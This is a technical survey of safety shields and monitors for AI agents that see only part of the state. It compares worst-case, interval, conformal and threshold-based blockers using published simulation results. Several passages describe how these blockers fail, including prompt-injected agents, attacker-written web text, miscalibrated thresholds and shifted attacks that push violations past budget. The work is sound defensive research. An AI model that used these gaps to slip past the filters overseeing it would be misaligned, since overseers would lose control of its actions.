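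If *done* is added as a REACH state, {other} is not winning, because no action leads from it to *done*. The starting support {own, other} isn't winning either, because the lookup may reveal {other}. The shield therefore can't guarantee anything from the start, even though a perfect lookup is available.

The remedy is to let the agent report back to the user. If this counts as settling the request, every support made up of *own* and *other* becomes winning, and the shield permits the lookup. In a real system, escalation has this role because it settles the request in every state. It also makes the guarantee easy to satisfy, since an agent that always reported back would meet the specification without ever cancelling a job.

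The shield also does not push the agent towards the goal. Carr and colleagues prove that the agent gets there with probability one if it is *fair*, meaning that it keeps trying every permitted action in any situation that keeps recurring, but they give no limit on the number of steps. In a sparse environment called Evade, a shielded agent that chose at random reached the exit in only 8% of episodes.

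### What the guarantee is worth

In the same study, unshielded agents entered a forbidden state in an average of 3,153 of 5,000 training episodes across six grid worlds, while shielded agents never did.

The proof covers every policy that uses only permitted actions, including that of an agent hijacked by a prompt injection. The blocker therefore does not need to know the agent's motive, which most blockers cannot see, as long as the designer can describe the harm as a state of the environment, such as a deleted job. A hijacked agent can still waste time, because nothing requires it to be fair.

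An attacker also gains nothing by making possible events more or less frequent, because the support depends only on which events are possible. The attacker would have to bring about something that the model treats as impossible. By contrast, the filter that Kumar and Sahaym tested failed when padded documents shifted its scores past a fixed threshold.

There is also a mathematical reason to give up probabilities. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) cites the known result that the quantitative version of the problem is undecidable, even approximately. No algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the goal with at least a given probability. The worst-case version is hard but solvable. Because the quantitative version is not, shields that use probabilities can offer only weaker guarantees, such as ones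 that cover a fixed number of steps.

### A chance of 0.0001 counts as much as 0.49

The main objection is that the worst-case rule ignores information the blocker may have. Scarbro and Mangal point out that a support does not distinguish a state with probability 0.49 from one with probability 0.0001. In the terms of the previous section, the worst-case rule is the expected-cost rule with an infinite C_M.

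The worst-case rule makes checking much less useful. With a lookup that was right 90% of the time, the expected-cost rule allowed the deletion after one favourable reply. Under the worst-case rule, the same reply changes nothing, because an out-of-date record could produce it even if the job were a colleague's. Ten independent favourable replies would reduce the chance that the job is a colleague's from 5% to about one in 66 billion, but the support would still be {own, other}.

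Scarbro and Mangal computed this kind of shield for a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a runway. The winning region was empty because the camera confused the 16 states so often that no support was safe, and the shield blocked almost every run from its first step. Carr and colleagues report a milder case in Evade, where their shield blocks moves with a very low risk of collision. Unshielded agents that made those moves rarely collided and earned rewards similar to those of shielded agents.

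The designer of a worst-case blocker doesn't have to list every conceivable state, but deciding which states count as possible still means choosing a probability threshold, if only informally. Whoever wrote that the lookup "always names the right owner" treated a small chance of error as zero.

Software can also leave out possible states by accident. Sheng and colleagues' planner represents its belief by a sample of states, initially 10,000, and checks the shield against that sample. They acknowledge that the sample may miss an unsafe state. If the draws are independent, a state with probability 0.0001 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 10,000.

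### Removing the shield after training

If a shield is too strict, one option is to use it only as a teacher. Carr and colleagues trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes and then removed it, either at once or by gradually lowering the probability that it applied. The table gives the average number of violations:

| Training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
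| Shield removed at once | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |
| Shield kept | 0 | 0 |

Gradual removal worked far better, although some of its advantage during training must come from the shield, which was still partly on. The five violations after training are stronger evidence that the agents had learned to avoid danger on their own.

That still leaves five, and the proof no longer applies. Carr and colleagues suggest the method for cases where a bad state is unfortunate but not critical. It suits an agent that is merely careless, but it would do little against prompt injection, where the attacker gives the agent a goal it did not have in training.

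### Building the shield in parts

Another difficulty is the number of supports, which can reach 2ⁿ − 1 for a model with n states, or more than a trillion for 40 states. Junges and colleagues avoid listing them all by using a logic solver to find simple winning policies, then extending the region from those. Their method can handle billions of supports, but Scarbro and Mangal found that one 344-state benchmark still had too many to explore.

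In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) split the model into overlapping pieces, such as the four quadrants of a grid. Each piece includes the states just beyond its border to account for what happens when the agent leaves. They compute a small shield for each piece and permit an action only if every shield permits it. They prove that the combination keeps the agent out of AVOID if the pieces together cover every state and every possible starting point.

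Computing the shield in pieces cut the time for a 101-cell maze from 598 seconds to 55. For a 401-cell maze, it took 1,605 seconds, while computing a single shield had not finished after 100,000. The paper describes the gain as two orders of magnitude in the size of the environment, but the sizes it lists suggest a smaller one. In a pursuit game, for example, the single shield handled 9,690 states and the combined one 49,235.

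Shields computed room by room can be stricter than a single shield for the whole grid. Sheng and colleagues, who also divide grids into rooms, show a cell from which the only safe route goes back into the previous room and out again. A single shield finds this route, but the room-by-room calculation misses it and treats the cell as losing. In Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu's tests, 75% of training runs succeeded with the combined room shields and 90% with the single shield, though both reached 95% after training.

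These divisions were chosen by hand. For a software agent, the obvious division is by resource, with one shield for files and another for email. But reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be safe, while doing both can leak the file. Neither shield's model includes that combined state, so the theorem's condition fails.

### Paying for a better view

A smaller support can only make more actions safe, so an agent can increase the number of actions it is allowed to take by gathering information. In Evade, the agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving. At one point the shield blocked moves to the south and east, and the agent scanned. The shield did not need to calculate the value of the information.

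Melcer and colleagues designed an environment called Flashlight around this trade-off. Two agents cross a grid without communicating, have to move at every step, and must not collide. Each sees only the neighbouring squares unless it turns on a flashlight, which shows the other agent up to five squares away for one step and then takes several steps to recharge. The reward doesn't penalise using the light, so the only drawback is the wait before the next use. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Shielding*, Tripakis and Amato (2024) describe how an agent can move freely just after using the light, but has to act conservatively as it loses track of the other agent.

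The average rewards on a six-by-six grid show what limited observation costs. Violations are in brackets, and none of the shielded agents had any:

| Steps to recharge | Shield using current view | Shield using current and previous view | Shield that sees everything | No shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65.4 | 74.9 | 84.7 | 83.4 (7.2) |
| 4 | 53.1 | 68.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 (5.1) |
| 5 | −20.6 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 83.5 (5.2) |
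| 6 | −23.8 | 30.0 | 76.9 | 83.5 (5.5) |

A shield with full information reduces performance little or not at all here. Most of the loss comes from the agents' limited ability to observe and communicate, and it grows quickly as they observe less often. Remembering a single earlier observation recovers much of the loss. The trend is clear, although these are averages over ten training runs and some of the lower figures are very uncertain.

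For the cancelled job, the ownership lookup corresponds to the flashlight, and it takes far less effort than five steps in the dark. But a lookup helps a worst-case shield only if it rules out a state completely, as an authoritative record does and a classifier's prediction does not.

### When nobody can list the states

All of this assumes that someone can write the model. Melcer and colleagues state that a simplified model is sound only if every real state corresponds to a state in the model and every real transition appears as a transition between the corresponding states. They concede that finding a useful simplification is usually an art when the real state space is very large.

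A language-model agent with shell access is close to the worst case for a shield. One command can run a script that the agent wrote a minute ago, and the script can do almost anything the account has permission to do. If the shield's model includes all those effects, nearly every state is one step from disaster, and the shield blocks the shell. If the model includes only the effects the designer expects, the shield permits the shell, but its guarantee doesn't cover unexpected effects, which are much of the reason for having a blocker.

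Listing the forbidden states is no easier. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer and colleagues say that shielding had been limited to environments with an approximate discrete model and a safety specification known in advance. Their method learns a shield without either, but only where the agents observe everything. Listing what a user might have meant by "cancel my job" is harder still, because the possible meanings have no natural limit.

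Attackers also make observations less useful. Anyone can write on a web page that the user owns the job, so a sound model has to treat that text as possible in every state, and reading it does not rule out any state. Sharing a system with other agents adds another problem, because two agents can each see that a port is free and then both try to take it. Yang and Yoshida, in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, note that one agent's action does not determine the joint result, and that most existing shields either assume a shared view of the whole system or ignore history.

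Melcer and colleagues warn that people may trust a shielded agent too much, even though the model, the specification or the software may be wrong. They recommend backup systems for anything safety-critical.

The theory is more useful when a developer replaces the shell with a few narrow operations. Suppose the cluster offers "delete this job if the user owns it" and checks the owner in the same step as deleting. From {own, other}, the operation can lead only to *done* or back to *other*. Both outcomes avoid *lost*, so the operation is safe in every possible state, and a worst-case shield that only has to avoid *lost* can permit it without knowing whose job it is.

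## Probabilistic theory: thresholds on an uncertain belief

The worst-case rule treats a very unlikely state the same as one with an even chance of being true, and the expected-cost rule relies on a single probability that may be wrong. Some blockers compromise by using probabilities but allowing for errors in them.

These blockers start from a list of the actions that would be acceptable if the state were known. Let Ω(s) be that list for state s. For the cancelled job, Ω(*own*) includes the deletion and Ω(*other*) does not. Given a belief b, the probability that action a is acceptable is

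φ_a(b) = Σ b(s), summed over the states s in which Ω(s) contains a.

The blocker permits action a if φ_a(b), the probability under belief b that a is in Ω(s), is at least the required safety level β. If every action outside Ω(s) counts as harmful, the probability of harm p is 1 − φ_a(b), so the blocker blocks a when p exceeds 1 − β. A β of 0.95 gives a blocking threshold of 0.05, which is appropriate when a missed harm is 19 times as bad as a false block.

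### One belief from point estimates

The simplest filter of this kind keeps one belief and updates it by Bayes' rule. The update requires the probability of each observation in each state, which engineers estimate by counting. If a lookup names the right owner for 80 of 100 test jobs, they estimate its probability of being right as 0.8.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses counts to predict how a run will continue. Its monitor describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. It learns from recorded runs how often one combination of facts follows another, then computes the probability that the current run will stay safe. In the paper's example, this probability is 0.86, below the required 0.9, so the monitor adds a warning to the agent's prompt. The method accounts for uncertainty about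 what will happen next, but it assumes that the monitor can observe the relevant facts about the current state.

A probability estimated from counts has a margin of error that the estimate alone does not show. One step in the stove example has an estimated probability of 31/184, or 17%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 23%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues had 30 recorded runs per scenario for their driving tests, and they acknowledge that a formal guarantee would need many more.

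Counts of zero are the most dangerous. If the owner lookup made no mistakes in ten trials, its estimated error rate is zero, and one favourable reply reduces the probability of *other* to zero. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid this false certainty in some of their models by adding one to the count of every possible event, but this still produces a single number.

### A set of beliefs from interval estimates

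Scarbro and Mangal replace each estimated probability with a range, so the same history leads to a set of beliefs. Their filter permits an action only if φ_a(b) ≥ β for every belief b in the set.

They illustrate this with two states and an action that is safe only in state 1. To connect it with the cancelled job, let state 1 be *own*, let state 2 be *other*, and let the observation be that the job's name contains the user's initials. Their ranges are:

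| | Lowest | Midpoint | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 beforehand | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of the observation in state 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Chance of the observation in state 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The probability of state 1 after the observation is lowest when the first two numbers are as low as possible and the third is as high as possible:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54

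A filter that used the midpoints as point estimates would get a higher figure:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.73

At β = 0.6, the interval filter blocks the action and the point-estimate filter allows it. A shield based on belief support blocks it at any β, because state 2 is still possible.

The two probabilistic filters give different results only when β is between 0.54 and 0.73, which is low for a deletion. At β = 0.99 both block, because initials in a job's name are weak evidence. Each further observation of the same strength multiplies the odds of state 1 by 0.8/0.3 in the midpoint calculation and by 0.7/0.4 in the worst case, so the point-estimate filter reaches 0.99 after five observations in total and the interval filter after nine. These counts assume that the observations are independent, so rereading the same name would not help.

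With more states, the exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to compute. Scarbro and Mangal therefore track only a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability, which they find by solving a series of optimization problems at every step. The bounds include every belief in the exact set and usually some others, so the approximation can add blocks but never remove any. The method was practical for their models with 16 and 50 states but not for the one with 82. A faster version checks a random sample of beliefs, but it has no guarantee because it may miss the worst one.

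### Why scarce data make the blocker stricter

The ranges come from labelled data, meaning cases whose true state is known. When an observation occurs in k of n cases from one state, Scarbro and Mangal use the Clopper–Pearson interval as the range of rates reasonably compatible with that count. The lower end of a 95% interval is the rate at which k or more occurrences would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which k or fewer would.

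The next table applies this to an observation that occurred in 80% of the labelled cases from state 1 and 30% of those from state 2, with a probability of exactly 0.5 beforehand:

| Labelled cases per state | Range in state 1 | Range in state 2 | Worst-case probability of state 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44–0.97 | 0.07–0.65 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.21–0.40 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.77–0.82 | 0.27–0.33 | 0.70 |

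The point estimate is 0.73 in every row. At β = 0.6, the interval filter blocks the action with ten cases per state and allows it with 100. With only ten, the ranges overlap so much that the observation might be more likely in state 2, so the worst case is below the starting 0.5.

The same thing happens with the owner lookup. Suppose again that there is a 5% chance that the job is a colleague's, and that the blocking threshold is about 1%. If the lookup was right in all ten tests on each kind of job, its true error rate could still be as high as 31%. In that worst case, p is still 2.3% after a favourable reply, so the filter blocks the deletion. After 50 correct tests of each kind, the error rate is at most about 7%, so the worst-case p falls to 0.4% and the filter allows the deletion. A team could do those tests in an afternoon, but labelled examples of rarer hidden states, such as a hijacked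 agent, are much harder to collect.

All the ranges have to be right at once, so Scarbro and Mangal divide the permitted chance of error among them. A model with 16 states and 16 observations has 256 ranges. If the permitted chance of error is 5%, each range gets about 0.02% and has to be wider as a result. They note that this is more cautious than necessary, because the counts within a state depend on one another.

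### Safety over many steps

The interval filter has a guarantee for whole runs. Let C be a set of safe states, and let γ be the lowest probability with which an action in Ω(s) keeps the system inside C for one more step. Let H be the number of steps. If the system starts in C and the true observation rates lie inside the ranges, the probability that it stays in C throughout is at least

(βγ)^H.

At each step, the chosen action belongs to Ω(s) with probability at least β, and an action in Ω(s) keeps the system safe with probability at least γ. Multiplying these probabilities over H steps gives the formula. The ranges come from a random sample, so the guarantee holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 95%.

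The bound falls quickly, even when γ = 1:

| β | 20 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.12 | below 0.000001 |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.82 |

A 95% guarantee over 200 actions would require a blocking threshold of about one in 3,900. Few teams could estimate observation rates precisely enough to permit any action at that threshold.

The formula gives a minimum, and the actual probability of staying safe is usually higher, because the formula assumes that every action is exactly at the threshold. If ten actions in a session each carried a 5% risk and the other 190 carried none, the session would have about a 0.60 probability of staying safe. In one of Scarbro and Mangal's simulations, 66% of runs avoided failure when the guarantee was 36%. The guarantee also covers runs in which the agent gets stuck, since an agent that does nothing can remain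 in C.

Hidden state does not cause this decay. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) prove a bound of the same form for a shield that sees the state perfectly, assuming the agent never gets stuck.

### A conformal set of states

Scarbro and colleagues' main proposal is a filter for agents that see the state imperfectly. It uses *conformal prediction*, which replaces a classifier's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 95%. The filter permits an action only if it is in Ω(s) for every state s in the set. This resembles the worst-case rule, except that the set leaves out states that the classifier scores as unlikely.

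The standard way to build the set uses labelled cases that the classifier did not see in training. For each one, engineers record the score the classifier gave to the true state. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, the fifth-lowest of these scores becomes the cutoff. For each new case, the set contains every state whose score reaches the cutoff.

Suppose a classifier gives *own* a score of 0.85 and *other* a score of 0.15. If the cutoff is 0.2, the set is {*own*} and the filter permits the deletion. A target of 99% would set the cutoff at the lowest of the 99 scores. If that score is 0.1, the set becomes {*own*, *other*} and the filter blocks the deletion. A higher target therefore tends to leave agents stuck more often.

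This method needs no model of how a state produces observations, which helps when the observation is a camera image or a page of text. But the 95% is an average over all cases. A filter could reach it with sets that contain the truth 99% of the time in the easiest nine-tenths of cases and only 60% of the time in the rest, and those may be the cases in which a block matters. The 95% target therefore differs from β, which applies to the action being judged. The filter also treats each observation separately, so it cannot build up confidence from several weak ones.

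Conformal prediction assumes *exchangeability*, roughly that calibration cases and later cases come from the same source and that their order does not matter. A blocker tends to violate this assumption because it changes which actions run, and so which states the agent reaches. Scarbro and colleagues describe their shield in the introduction as having a local safety guarantee, but for this reason they leave the guarantee unproved in the technical part. They suggest collecting new calibration data with the shield running and repeating the process, but leave open whether that would establish the guarantee.

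### When conditions change after calibration

Scarbro and Mangal distinguish two kinds of change. In the first, the agent behaves differently and reaches different states, but each state still produces observations at the same rates. In the second, the rates themselves change. The three filters respond differently:

| Filter | Agent reaches different states | Observation rates change |
|---|---|---|
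| Point estimates | Rates still apply | Wrong by an unknown amount |
| Intervals | Rates still apply | Valid if the new rates are within the ranges |
| Conformal set | Coverage may fail | Coverage may fail |

In the cancelled-job example, a team would cause the first kind of change by switching to an agent that picks colleagues' jobs more often. The team would have to update the starting belief, but the share of the user's own jobs whose names contain the user's initials would stay the same. The second kind would occur if people stopped putting their initials in job names, or if an attacker named a job after somebody else.

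The intervals offer less protection against the second kind than you might think from the table. Their width depends on how many cases the team labelled, not on how much the world will change. Labelling more cases improves the estimate but narrows the interval, which leaves less room for change. In the earlier example, a fall in the state 1 rate from 0.80 to 0.75 stays inside the interval based on 100 cases but falls outside the one based on 1,000.

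Reweighting the calibration cases can correct for some shifts. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a blocker for agents that operate phones, and proposes giving more weight to calibration cases from apps that are more common in actual use. This corrects for a different mix of apps, but it would not help if a redesign changed what a dangerous screen looks like within one app.

### Setting the threshold from a false-alarm budget

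A developer can also set a threshold without modelling states. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) use a second model to score the output after each step, with higher scores for safer output. Their monitor raises an alarm the first time the score drops below a threshold, which they choose to keep false alarms within a limit set in advance.

To set the threshold, they take n runs that people or a stronger model have labelled safe and note the lowest score in each. They then choose the highest threshold for which

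(false alarms among the n runs + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the budget. With 199 safe runs and a budget of 5%, the threshold may cause up to nine false alarms. If later runs are exchangeable with these, the expected share of safe runs that trigger an alarm is at most 5%. A stricter version keeps the rate within budget for all but a small share of possible calibration samples, at the price of a more cautious threshold.

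The budget applies to the whole run, however many steps it has, and the developer does not need to assume that errors at different steps are independent.

Schirmer and colleagues tested the method on written solutions to mathematics problems and on harmful conversations, and false alarms stayed within budget. They compared it with *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). After each step, *E-valuator* estimates how many times likelier all the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. In the ideal case, a 5% false-alarm budget means raising an alarm when that ratio reaches 20. *E-valuator* caught somewhat more wrong solutions, but the single threshold caught them earlier, after about half of the solution.

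A monitor can keep to its budget and still catch almost nothing if its signal is useless. Schirmer and colleagues' monitor caught almost all harmful outputs in one dataset with a detector trained for the task, but less than 80% in another dataset with a general-purpose detector. For the mathematics problems, they also tried using the model's own confidence in its words, which needs no separate detector. At a budget of about 30%, the monitor caught roughly half of the wrong solutions with this signal, compared with over 90% with a dedicated checker.

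The budget has other gaps when the monitor is an action blocker. A "safe run" must be safe as a whole, so the budget does not count legitimate actions blocked in a session that also contains a harmful one. It also covers only the first alarm, though a blocked agent usually carries on and tries something else.

Scarce data affect this method and the interval filter in opposite ways. Sadhuka and colleagues show that their method needs at least log δ / log(1 − α) successful runs, where α is the false-alarm budget and δ is the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For α = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 299 runs. With fewer, the monitor stays within its false-alarm budget but is useless, because the threshold becomes infinite and it never raises an alarm.

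### Budgets for missed harm

The same calibration can limit missed harm instead. Schirmer and colleagues calibrate on runs labelled unsafe and choose the lowest threshold that keeps the miss rate within a set limit. The number of false alarms then depends on the quality of the signal, and false alarms were frequent when they required a low miss rate. A developer with one threshold can set any limit on misses or on false alarms, but cannot count on meeting both limits.

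Feng and colleagues limit the probability that a proposed action is harmful and runs, so a 1% budget caps the harmful actions that run at 1% of all proposals. They describe this as at most 1% of the actions the agent carries out, but that share can be higher. If the blocker stops half of all proposals, up to 2% of the actions that run could be harmful. How strict the budget is also depends on the base rate of harmful proposals. When 2% of proposals are harmful, a blocker can miss half of the harmful ones and still meet a 1% budget. When the base rate is below 1%, it can allow everything.

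A low average violation rate can also hide a high rate in one category. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examines the individual fields of a tool call, such as an email's recipient and text. Fields that decide where an action goes made up about 12% of all fields in the data, so a 1% budget across all fields would permit a violation rate of about 8% in these fields if all the violations fell there. In one test with a 10% budget, the overall rate was only 2.9%, but the blocker allowed every attacked field of this kind.

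Their solution is to set a separate budget and threshold for each type of field, which requires enough data on each type. With n examples of a type, the smallest budget they can certify is 1/(n + 1). Passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in each calibration set, too few for a 1% budget, so they had to pool credentials with other high-risk fields. The resulting guarantee covers the pooled group but not credentials on their own.

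Rahman and colleagues also show that a threshold can fail when attackers change their methods. They set a single threshold using attacks whose text the agent copied word for word, then tested it on attacks whose text no longer appeared verbatim. In the fields that decide where an action goes, violations averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case, against a limit of 2%. Recalibrating their own method on the new attacks lowered the average to 0.04%, but the detector could barely recognize these attacks, so the blocker had to stop or change 84% of legitimate fields.

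## Simulation experiments: failures, stuck agents and safe runs

In a simulation, the experimenters know the true state even though the filter doesn't, so they can count every failure. Scarbro and Mangal compared five filters on four small systems:

| System | Task | States | Observations | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | Keep an aircraft near the centre line of a runway, using a camera | 16 | 16 | 20 |
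| Obstacle | Avoid obstacles on a 7×7 grid | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole | Balance a pole on a moving cart | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel | Avoid crashing or running out of fuel on a 7×7 grid | 344 | 29 | 30 |

A neural network trained on each task without a filter proposed the actions. When the filter blocked a proposal, the simulator chose at random among the permitted actions. A run *failed* if it reached a forbidden state, got *stuck* if the filter blocked every action, and was *safe* if neither happened before the last step, even if it never reached a goal.

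The interval filter, a faster version of it that samples beliefs, and the single-belief filter use the history of observations. A simpler filter uses only the current observation, and the support-based shield ignores probabilities. Scarbro and Mangal ran each filter 200 times per condition. For every filter with a threshold, they tried nine values of β (the required probability that an action is acceptable) from 0.50 to 0.95.

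### The settings with the fewest failures

This table gives the percentage of runs that failed, then the percentage that got stuck, at the β with the fewest failures. The remaining runs were safe.

| Filter | TaxiNet | Obstacle | CartPole | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 5.5 / 80.5 | too slow | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 | 8.5 / 86 | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 | 16 / 52.5 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 84 |
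| Current observation | 8.5 / 91.5 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | 0 / 97.5 |
| Belief support | 9 / 91 | 1 / 99 | 1.5 / 0 | too many supports |

On TaxiNet, the interval filter's failure rate was ten percentage points lower than the single-belief filter's, and its rate of stuck runs was six points higher. The current-observation filter and the support-based shield failed less often only because nearly every run got stuck, and neither produced any safe runs. The support-based shield had no winning region.

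Even with the interval filter at its best setting, β = 0.90, a quarter of TaxiNet runs failed. That setting allows a lot of risk to build up over 20 steps, and the camera often left several positions plausible. At the stricter β = 0.95, 34% of runs failed. The increase may be chance, but a stricter filter can cause failures over a whole run because each block sends the aircraft somewhere else, here at random.

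Obstacle has 50 states but only three possible observations, so a filter without memory can do little except block. The support-based shield did just as badly, although Carr and colleagues had used one successfully on their own version of the game. In that version, each observation gave the agent little information, but the information was accurate. Scarbro and Mangal added noise, which probably explains the difference, because an observation that may be false rules out fewer states.

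The choice of filter made almost no difference on CartPole, because one observation nearly reveals the state. Likewise, any sensible rule would work for the cancelled job if the cluster kept a reliable record of owners and ownership were the only question.

A trained controller could solve the original Refuel task almost perfectly, so Scarbro and Mangal made it harder by hiding the two facts that matter most, whether the rover has crashed and whether it has any fuel left. Every filter they could run then had zero failures, but at least 84% of runs got stuck.

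The experiments also tested unfavourable observation rates, found by searching within the interval filter's ranges. On TaxiNet, 27% of runs then failed and 34.5% got stuck with the interval filter at its best setting, compared with 37.5% and 14% with the single-belief filter. On Obstacle, however, the single-belief filter's failure rate fell from 16% to 12%. The search had tuned the rates against the interval filter, so these results are weak evidence about an attacker who targets whichever filter is in use.

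### The settings with the most safe runs

The ranking changes if β is whatever gives the most safe runs. The figures are again failed, then stuck:

| Filter | TaxiNet | Obstacle | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 25.5 / 21.5 | 20.5 / 48.5 | too slow |
| Sampled beliefs | 39 / 1 | 21.5 / 46 | 0.5 / 81 |
| Single belief | 36 / 1 | 30 / 28 | 0.5 / 37.5 |
| Current observation | 64 / 0 | 12.5 / 78 | 3 / 0 |

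The single-belief filter now has the highest share of safe runs on TaxiNet (63%, against 53% for the interval filter) and on Obstacle (42% against 31%). On Refuel, the current-observation filter leads by a wide margin with 97%. The ranking on CartPole does not change.

Which table matters depends on how much worse a failed run is than a stuck one. Suppose a safe run has a penalty of 0, a stuck run 1 and a failed run r. Per 100 TaxiNet runs, the total penalty is 36r + 1 for the single-belief filter from the second table and 25.5r + 21.5 for the interval filter. Leaving the aircraft parked has a penalty of 100, if a parked aircraft counts as stuck and never fails. The interval filter then has the lowest penalty only when r is between about 2 and 3 on TaxiNet, and between about 2.7 and 3.5 on Obstacle. If a failure is ten times as bad as a stuck run, not running either system is better than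 running it with any of these filters.

The interval filter's advantage on TaxiNet is also uncertain. With 200 runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the lowest failure rates overlap, at 20–32% for the interval filter and 29–43% for the single-belief filter. Picking the best of nine settings also makes both filters look better than they are. In a separate test that varied the width of the ranges under unfavourable rates, the best interval setting gave 27% failures and 19.5% stuck runs, while the best single-belief setting gave 29.5% and 0.5%. It is hard to justify 19 points more stuck runs for a 2.5-point reduction in failures. The evidence for the interval filter is stronger on Obstacle, where its lowest failure rate was 5.5%, compared with 16% for the single-belief filter.

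On Refuel, switching from the current-observation filter to the single-belief filter avoids 2.5 failures per 100 runs but adds 37.5 stuck runs, so the switch is worthwhile only if a failure is more than 15 times as bad as a stuck run. The crudest filter may have succeeded mostly because of the controller, which used its last ten observations and actions. Scarbro and Mangal's comparison includes no runs without a filter, so we can't tell how many failures any of the filters prevented.

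Scarbro and Mangal also tested the conformal filter of Scarbro and colleagues on TaxiNet, using simulated camera data that made the task harder for every filter. At 99.5% coverage, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck. At 95% coverage, none got stuck but 75% failed. Results were much less extreme for the interval filter (32% failed, 46% stuck) and the single belief (47% failed, 15% stuck). The conformal filter ignores history, which hurts its performance here. The comparison is a little unfair to it, though, because they tried only three coverage levels, against six values of β for the other filters.

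### Agents that always have a move and never arrive

Counting stuck runs can also understate how much a shield over-blocks. Yang and Yoshida put two robots on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles and had each robot choose randomly among its permitted moves. Without a shield, the robots collided in 72.7% of runs. Two shields, one conservative and one permissive, each prevented all collisions. Both robots reached their targets in only 5.1% of runs with the conservative shield, compared with 92.9% with the permissive one.

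The conservative shield often allowed a robot only to stay where it was. Because staying still counts as a permitted action, none of the shield's runs counted as stuck, and it would have had a perfect score on the measure in the tables above.

How well the permissive shield worked depended heavily on what the robots could see. When they could not see any neighbouring cells, the shield ran out of safe actions in 32.5% of runs, and only 29.5% of runs succeeded.

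### Learning with and without a shield

In Scarbro and Mangal's tests, the controller had already finished learning. Carr and colleagues used the shield during training, in six grid games with 37 to 5,976 states, and it prevented every violation.

The shielded agents also tended to learn faster, because they succeeded more often. In Obstacle, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield, it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps. In Evade, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the exit from about 1% to 8%, which was still so low that learning was slow.

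Information alone did not replace the shield. Carr and colleagues gave some unshielded agents a running list of the possible states, and these agents learned faster but still made unsafe moves. One agent also received the shield's list of permitted actions but was free to ignore it. It did much worse on Obstacle than a shielded agent that saw only the raw observations. When agents could see the full state, even unshielded ones quickly learned the best policy, so hidden state was a large part of the difficulty.

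A shielded agent can do worse than an unshielded one when time is short. In Carr and colleagues' version of Refuel, the shield sends the rover back to recharge whenever going on might leave it without fuel. When episodes lasted only about 13 steps, the unshielded rover took the risk and often reached the goal, but the shielded one never did. The difference faded in longer episodes. Two of the five learning algorithms they tested struggled to find the best policy even with a shield.

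### Substituting a recovery action

In all these counts, a stuck agent ranks as less bad than a failed one, but the simulations end when the agent gets stuck. They do not show what then happens to an aircraft halfway along a runway or a database halfway through a migration.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built a guardrail for language-model agents that replaces a dangerous action with a safer one. It needs a number ℓ(s) for how far state s is from failure, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or the money left in a budget. A negative number means failure. The guardrail, called ReGuard, then learns to estimate

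Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(s′), E[max Q(z′, a′)]},

where z is the model's internal representation of the text it has received, s′ and z′ are the next state and representation, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Roughly, Q is the smallest margin the agent can expect from now on if it takes action a and then does its best to stay safe. If Q is positive, the proposed action runs. Otherwise, ReGuard runs the action with the highest Q.

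Pandya and colleagues trained a small language model, with one billion parameters, to do this from text descriptions of a simulated car. When each model steered the whole way, the results were:

| Model steering the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Reference controller that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another model's safety verdicts | 44.4% | 55.6% |
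| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Newer models may well do better without special training. ReGuard blocked only 1% of the actions from which recovery was possible, but it caught only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery then failed, because it overestimated how often its driving could recover.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter on three other models and compared it with a guardrail that could only stop the car. The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate because the simulation ended before the crash. They call this cheating, and a real car at speed couldn't avoid a crash this way. The stop-only guardrail also didn't help the car reach its goal more often.

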